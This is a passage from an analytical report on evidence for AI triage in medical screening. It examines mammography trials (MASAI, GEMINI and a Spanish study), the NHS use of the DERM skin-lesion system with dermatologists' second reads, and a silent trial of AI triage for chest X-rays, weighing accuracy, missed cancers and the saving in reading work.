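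A deeper objection is that better models may leave people with little to add. In the fact-checking calculation, GPT-5.6 Sol alone is almost as accurate as the best possible division of work. If that became common, most team tests would cost more than a test of the AI alone and show the same thing. But in the same calculation, accuracy falls by more than three points when people make every final decision, and a test of the AI alone would not reveal that loss.

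If a system's safety claim depends on its reviewers, the operator needs to test the AI and reviewers together, even if the rest of the field doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues' method could reduce the amount of testing. An operator could measure its reviewers' curve once, recalculate the best division of cases between them and the AI for each new model, and test people again before a major change. If the AI alone then does as well as any division, the operator needs a reason other than average accuracy to keep sending cases to people. If the reason is that reviewers stop rare disasters, the operator can use planted cases to check whether they do.

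## What screening deployments have shown

Medical screening provides some of the strongest field evidence on these systems, including a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. Some programmes use AI to reduce the number of people who read each image, though at least one person still reads it. In others, nobody reads the images that the AI scores as lowest risk, so a cancer it misses may go undetected until symptoms appear or the next screening round.

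Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Suppose that, with AI, a share *d* of mammograms still get two readers, a share *u* get none and the rest get one. The number of readings then falls by

saving = (1 − *d* + *u*) / 2

In a programme that normally uses two readers, these readings can fall by at most 50% if somebody reads every image (*u* = 0). A larger cut means that some images go unread.

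### The MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) presents the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

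The software assigned readers. According to Sossavi and colleagues, it also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more, and radiologists recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless they saw an obvious false positive. A person still read every image, so the AI decided no cases on its own.

The scores divide mammograms into tenths by risk, so about 10% should score 10. If *d* is 0.1 and *u* is zero, the formula gives a saving of 45%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the trial measured 44%.

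| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers between screening rounds | 82 | 93 |
| The same, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive cancers between rounds | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The results include any effect the new arrangement had on the radiologists, such as lone readers taking less care with images that had low scores. The trial cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the recall rule.

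### Cancers between screening rounds

An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. They are a good check on screening because they show which women were wrongly reassured. They also tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers. Counting only the cancers found at screening can mislead, since a programme could find many slow-growing cancers and still miss the dangerous ones.

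MASAI mainly tested whether AI support would raise the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is just below 1.20, so AI support met the trial's criterion. But the range includes both a 35% decrease and an 18% increase, so the trial does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. An 18% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

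The difference in sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Most of the 76 additional cancers found would probably have caused no symptoms within two years, and some might never have caused any.

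Finding a cancer years early can save a life, but it leads to needless treatment if the cancer would never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many of the extra cancers were harmless. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for *in situ* ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so.

Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. The MASAI trial supports this practice if a human still reads every image, but it provides no direct evidence for programmes that leave some images without a human reader.

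### Triage and replacing the second reader

Sossavi and colleagues combined 13 studies with about 1.03 million screening examinations. In *triage* designs, the AI's score determines how many people, if any, read an image. In other designs, the AI replaces one of two readers, and its disagreements with the other reader usually go to *arbitration*, where one or more additional radiologists decide. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

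| Change from usual reading | Triage | AI replaces one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | +2% (−2% to +7%) | −2% (−8% to +5%) |
| Women recalled | −11% (−18% to −4%) | +12% (−10% to +39%) |
| First reads | −44% to −70% | About −50% in most studies |
| Cases sent to arbitration | Fewer or about the same | −21% to +305% |

The range for first reads excludes an early triage study in which the AI cleared only 19% of images. Triage looks better on recalls and arbitration, but almost all of the evidence comes from simulations.

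Replacing one of two human readers with AI can shift work to arbitration instead of removing it. In an Australian simulation, arbitration rose by 305%, from about 5% of examinations to 20%. If arbitrating a case takes one radiologist as long as two ordinary readings, the usual system takes the equivalent of 210 readings for every 100 women (200 initial readings and 10 for arbitration), and the AI system takes 140 (100 and 40), a saving of one third. If three radiologists each spend that long on every arbitrated case, the totals are 230 and 220, and the saving falls to 4%.

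Using AI does not always increase the number of cases sent to arbitration. In a prospective Swedish study of 55,581 women, one radiologist and AI sent 21% fewer cases to arbitration than two radiologists did, and found 261 cancers compared with 250. The number of arbitrations depends on how often the AI and the radiologist disagree, and so partly on the AI's threshold for flagging a case.

Of the 13 studies, only that one and an early report from MASAI were prospective. Every triage study that left images unread was therefore a simulation on past images, with the usual assumption that radiologists would read the remaining images as before. Six of the 13 studies counted only cancers found at screening, so they could not detect a rise in interval cancers.

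### Choosing how much work to save

A headline such as "AI cuts reading by half" can reflect the operator's choice of cut-off more than the AI's ability. In one simulation that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the researchers chose a cut-off in advance because they expected it to exclude about half of the examinations. It excluded 49%, and the system found 121 cancers instead of 127. A different cut-off would have changed both the reduction in reading and the number of missed cancers.

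In the triage studies, triage found almost the same number of cancers as usual reading because researchers set each threshold to preserve the screening programme's past sensitivity. The studies' similar results show that researchers could find such a threshold in their own data, which is easier than choosing one that will still work next year.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, which compared 17 ways of using one AI tool on the same 10,889 women. All the women had the usual double reading, which found 106 cancers. The radiologists did not see the AI's results at that stage.

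In the live part of the study, senior readers reviewed 1,345 cases in which the AI had recommended a recall and the original readers had not. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Most reviews took 30 seconds or less. The senior readers often rejected the AI's recommendation after comparing the image with the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI had not used.

The researchers simulated the rest. In the triage designs, a first radiologist read every image and the AI could replace the second. The table shows four of the 17 designs.

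| Use of AI | Cancers found | Recalls | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check after two readers | +11 | +11.3% | +6% |
| Replaces second reader if AI and first reader both see no reason to recall | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both of the above | +11 | −0.8% | −31% |
| Replaces second reader whenever AI and first reader agree, with the AI set to flag fewer images | −1 | −5.8% | −44% |

A programme with enough radiologists might choose the first design, and one with a long queue for follow-up tests might choose the second. A programme with a severe shortage of readers might accept one missed cancer for the saving in the last row. No single design is correct for every programme, and a purchaser who hears only the largest saving and the largest gain in detection may not realise that they come from different designs.

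The saving also depends on how many people review each case the AI raises. The 31% in the third row is for one reviewer. With two it falls to 25%, and with three to 19%.

The live study also revealed problems that a simulation on clean data would miss. A session timeout kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and the AI could not read roughly a tenth of the images it received, so the benefits would be smaller if averaged over everyone who came for screening. At the same threshold, the AI recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. De Vries and colleagues suggest natural variation or a software change in the mammography machines as possible causes. Operators cannot assume that a fixed threshold will keep the workload constant.

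Women in the British programme are screened every three years, so the count of interval cancers is not yet available. GEMINI so far shows how many more cancers the AI helped to find, but not how many both the AI and the human readers missed.

### Leaving mammograms unread

In a Spanish trial that went further than MASAI, Elías-Cabot and colleagues let AI clear low-risk mammograms without a human reading them and used it to support radiologists on the rest. Workload fell by 62.1% for standard digital mammograms and 65.5% for tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast. Both reductions exceed the 50% maximum for a programme that keeps one reader per image.

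For standard mammograms, the system found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose by 1.3%. Both measures were stable for tomosynthesis. Overall, the trial did not show that the design was no worse than double reading. The extra recalls may explain this result, which does not prove that the design causes harm.

The higher detection rate is also weak evidence that the AI cleared the unread images correctly. Suppose that radiologists with AI support find 20 more cancers among the images they read, while the AI clears 8 images with cancers that two radiologists would have caught. The programme reports 12 more cancers than before, but 8 women have their cancers diagnosed later. The programme can find these missed cancers only by following up the women whose images the AI cleared.

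*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 26 studies, concludes that the evidence supports AI for triage and as a second reader, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. Accuracy varied so much between studies that the average cannot predict how a tool will perform in a new programme. The larger and more precise gains in detection came from studies without randomisation, and differences between the groups of women could explain this pattern.

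De Vries and colleagues report that AI is already in routine use in Denmark's Capital Region, where it has reduced the human reading of mammograms by 33.5%. A saving of that size is possible even if a person reads every mammogram. No routine service appears to have published results from leaving mammograms unread by a person.

### Skin lesions and the NHS

Britain's National Health Service allows DERM, an AI system from the company Skin Analytics, to discharge some patients from its urgent skin cancer pathway without a clinician's review. After a family doctor makes an urgent referral, staff photograph the mole or other lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM classifies the image.

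If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. If it labels the lesion cancerous or pre-cancerous, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do. For people with black or brown skin, a clinician should review the case even when DERM labels the lesion benign, because there is too little evidence about how accurate it is for them.

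These rules come from NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). NICE advises the health service on which treatments and technologies to use. In May 2025 it recommended DERM for three years, on condition that the company collects more evidence and users monitor the system's performance.

NICE had been more cautious nine months earlier. Its draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the health service used DERM and warned that the system might miss 1 in 20 melanomas, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers. The final guidance contains the same 95% sensitivity for melanoma, from the same company data, but the committee gave more weight to the alternative to using DERM. It found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do.

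Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists, but neither established that DERM misses no more cancers than they do. In one, DERM caught 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs caught 97.0%. In the other, DERM caught 96.0% and dermatologists who saw patients in person caught 93.8%. The confidence intervals overlap in both studies, but neither study tested whether the two were equivalent. In the first, the confidence interval for DERM ran from 84.7% to 98.1%.

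The case for accepting some uncertainty is that delays in the existing service also harm people. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, over 650,000 people entered the urgent pathway in 2023–24, and 120,000 did not get a diagnosis or an all-clear within the 28-day standard. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer.

NICE left open whether DERM shortens those waits. Its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists the essential evidence gaps as DERM's effect on appointments, biopsies, costs and time to diagnosis, the share of lesions it can assess, and its accuracy on darker skin. NICE wants data both from services that use DERM alone and from those that add a clinician's review. It revised the list of gaps in March 2026 but left the recommendations unchanged.

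Skin Analytics must collect the evidence, and its *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says that hospitals need not take part unless they have agreed to. If only well-organised hospitals volunteer, the results could be better than a typical hospital would get.

### How many patients DERM would discharge

*Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, February 2026) is an analysis by NICE's outside assessors. They searched for studies in November 2023, and NICE's committee had already used the work before it was published. The assessors calculated what would happen if DERM made every discharge decision alone.

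| | Share of lesions that DERM assessed |
|---|---|
| Discharged or treated locally | 52.3% |
| Referred to a dermatologist | 47.7% |
| Discharged despite being cancerous | 0.8% |
| Discharged despite being melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma | 0.2% |

The 0.8% is a share of all assessed lesions; among discharged lesions, the share is 1.5%, or about 1 in 65. Most of these cancers would be basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. About 1 in 250 discharged lesions would be one of the two more dangerous kinds of skin cancer. DERM's overall sensitivity for cancer was 96.1%.

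NHS England expects DERM to discharge about 30% of cases, which is lower than the 52% discharge rate among assessed lesions. Part of the difference is that DERM cannot assess about a quarter of lesions, including those under nails or hidden by hair, so 52% of assessed lesions is 39% of all lesions. The rest may come from different assumptions about false alarms. In its economic model, the company assumes that DERM clears 42% of lesions without cancer, while Walton and colleagues put the figure at 65.4%. If DERM cleared 42% and 6% of referrals had cancer, it would discharge about 40% of the lesions it assessed and 30% of all lesions.

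The exclusions make DERM's accuracy look better than it would be across all patients, since some of the excluded lesions are hard to judge from a photograph. The sensitivity estimate is also subject to verification bias, because dermatologists usually did not biopsy lesions they judged harmless.

### The value of a second read

Many hospitals have had a dermatologist check the lesions that DERM labels benign. With this *second read*, a human reviews cases that DERM would otherwise have decided alone. It also serves as an audit, because it shows how often DERM is wrong.

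NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, commissioned by the British government, covers four hospital groups. Second readers overturned 754 of DERM's discharge decisions, or 36%, which implies they checked about 2,100. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 307 of the 754 cases. Seven of the 754 were cancer, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinoma.

It took about 300 second reads to find one cancer, which cost about £5,100 at the company's charge of £17 per read. The second reads also led to about 108 further hospital reviews per cancer found, and these take up the dermatologists' time that DERM was meant to free. In the evaluation's economic models, dropping the second read slightly lowered costs and slightly improved health, though the evaluators call the health results broadly inconclusive.

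Seven cancers in 2,100 is a rate of 0.33%, far below the 1.5% implied by Walton and colleagues. The hospitals and patients differed, but second readers may also have missed cancers. The evaluation found no patients who returned within six months after a wrong discharge, but six months is a short time for slow-growing tumours.

Another estimate in NICE's guidance suggests that second readers miss some cancers. If DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, adding a second read raises the figure to about 98%, which means the second readers find about 60% of the cancers that DERM missed. Dermatologists in the comparative studies caught 94% to 97% of cancers among ordinary referrals, so the cancers DERM misses are probably harder for people as well.

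NHS England advises hospitals to start with a second read and to let DERM discharge patients on its own once they are confident in the system. Hospitals could still keep second reads for a random sample of patients to estimate how many cancers DERM misses.

Doctors and patients have been reluctant to give up the dermatologist's second read. In one survey reported by Walton and colleagues, only 17% of consultants agreed that benign-looking lesions needed no review by a dermatologist. That 17% may be one person, since NICE's draft describes a staff survey with six respondents. But the larger evaluation also found that the second read reassured staff and patients.

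### Chest X-rays in a silent trial

For chest X-rays, regulatory approval came before evidence from actual use. In March 2022, a program called ChestLink received European approval to report, without a radiologist, the X-rays it classifies as normal, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. The study AuntMinnie describes tested ChestLink on the X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, not in a service where radiologists left some images unread.

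A silent trial is a safer way to test such a tool on a hospital's own patients. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran another program in the background at five British hospital sites for 12 months. It analysed 63,083 X-rays of adults and classified 12,422 (20%) as normal.

The researchers used language software to sort the radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal, then compared those labels with the AI's results. The AI caught 97% of the abnormal images but cleared only 35% of the normal ones. Nearly half the images from these hospitals were abnormal, so even a perfect AI could have cleared only about 53% of all images.

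Experts then examined the disagreements in a *failure analysis*. Based on the published percentages, about 750 of the cleared images had reports that appeared abnormal. The language software had misread 412 of these reports. The experts judged 31 of the remaining 340 or so cases to be clinically significant misses, most of which were subtle or overlapped other structures.

Without the failure analysis, about 6% of the images the AI cleared would have counted as errors. With it, clinically significant misses make up 0.25% of cleared images, or 1 in 400. Storey and colleagues report a rate of 0.05%, which is correct as a share of all 63,083 images but is only a fifth of the risk for a patient whose image the AI clears.

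Even 0.25% may be too low, because the experts reviewed only the images on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed, so they would not have caught a tumour that both overlooked. Such errors would mean that some cleared images are not normal, though they would not make the AI worse than the radiologist it would replace. Storey and colleagues propose giving cleared images lower priority for reporting, so a person would still read them.

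Danish research supports similar coverage. The radiologist Louis Plesner told Medical Xpress (2024) that an AI tool could have reported more than 20% of all chest X-rays at the hospitals in one study. In an earlier study, the figure for outpatients was 11.6%, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Coverage varied far more in the review by Vasilev and colleagues, because it depends on the threshold and on how many patients are healthy.

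Plesner also found that the AI's mistakes were, on average, more serious for patients than radiologists' mistakes, probably because radiologists know why a patient came in. An AI with the same miss rate as a radiologist could therefore do more harm. He concluded that an AI that reports normal images without a radiologist has to be more sensitive than radiologists. According to RSNA, a radiologists' society, he thinks hospitals need a prospective test before they adopt the method widely. As with mammograms, no routine service appears to have published results from leaving chest X-rays unread by radiologists.

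### Which premises the studies tested

The table sets each piece of evidence against the five premises behind the claim that escalation makes a system safe.

| Evidence | 1. Sends hard cases to people | 2. Kept cases are safe | 3. Reviewers judge well | 4. People are available at a bearable cost | 5. Better than the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Partly: chose which images got two readers | No kept cases | Yes, as part of the whole | Number of readings only | Yes, against double reading |
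| Simulations that left mammograms unread | On past images | On past images, sometimes without follow-up | Assumed | Number of readings only | Simulated |
| GEMINI | Partly: live for the extra check | No kept cases | Live for the extra check, otherwise assumed | Number of readings, mostly simulated | Simulated, without interval cancers |
| Spanish mammography trial | As part of the whole | Not from detection rates alone | As part of the whole | Workload only | Not established |
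| DERM | Yes, for lesions it can assess | Partly, through second reads | Rough estimate for second reads | Open | Open |
| Chest X-ray silent trial | Yes | Against radiologists' reports | No | No | No |

MASAI provides the best evidence on the fifth premise, but it did not test the second because a human read every image. DERM and the chest X-ray program provide some evidence on the second premise, but no randomised trial has tested either service as a whole. On the fourth premise, the mammography studies mostly measured the number of readings rather than how long patients waited.
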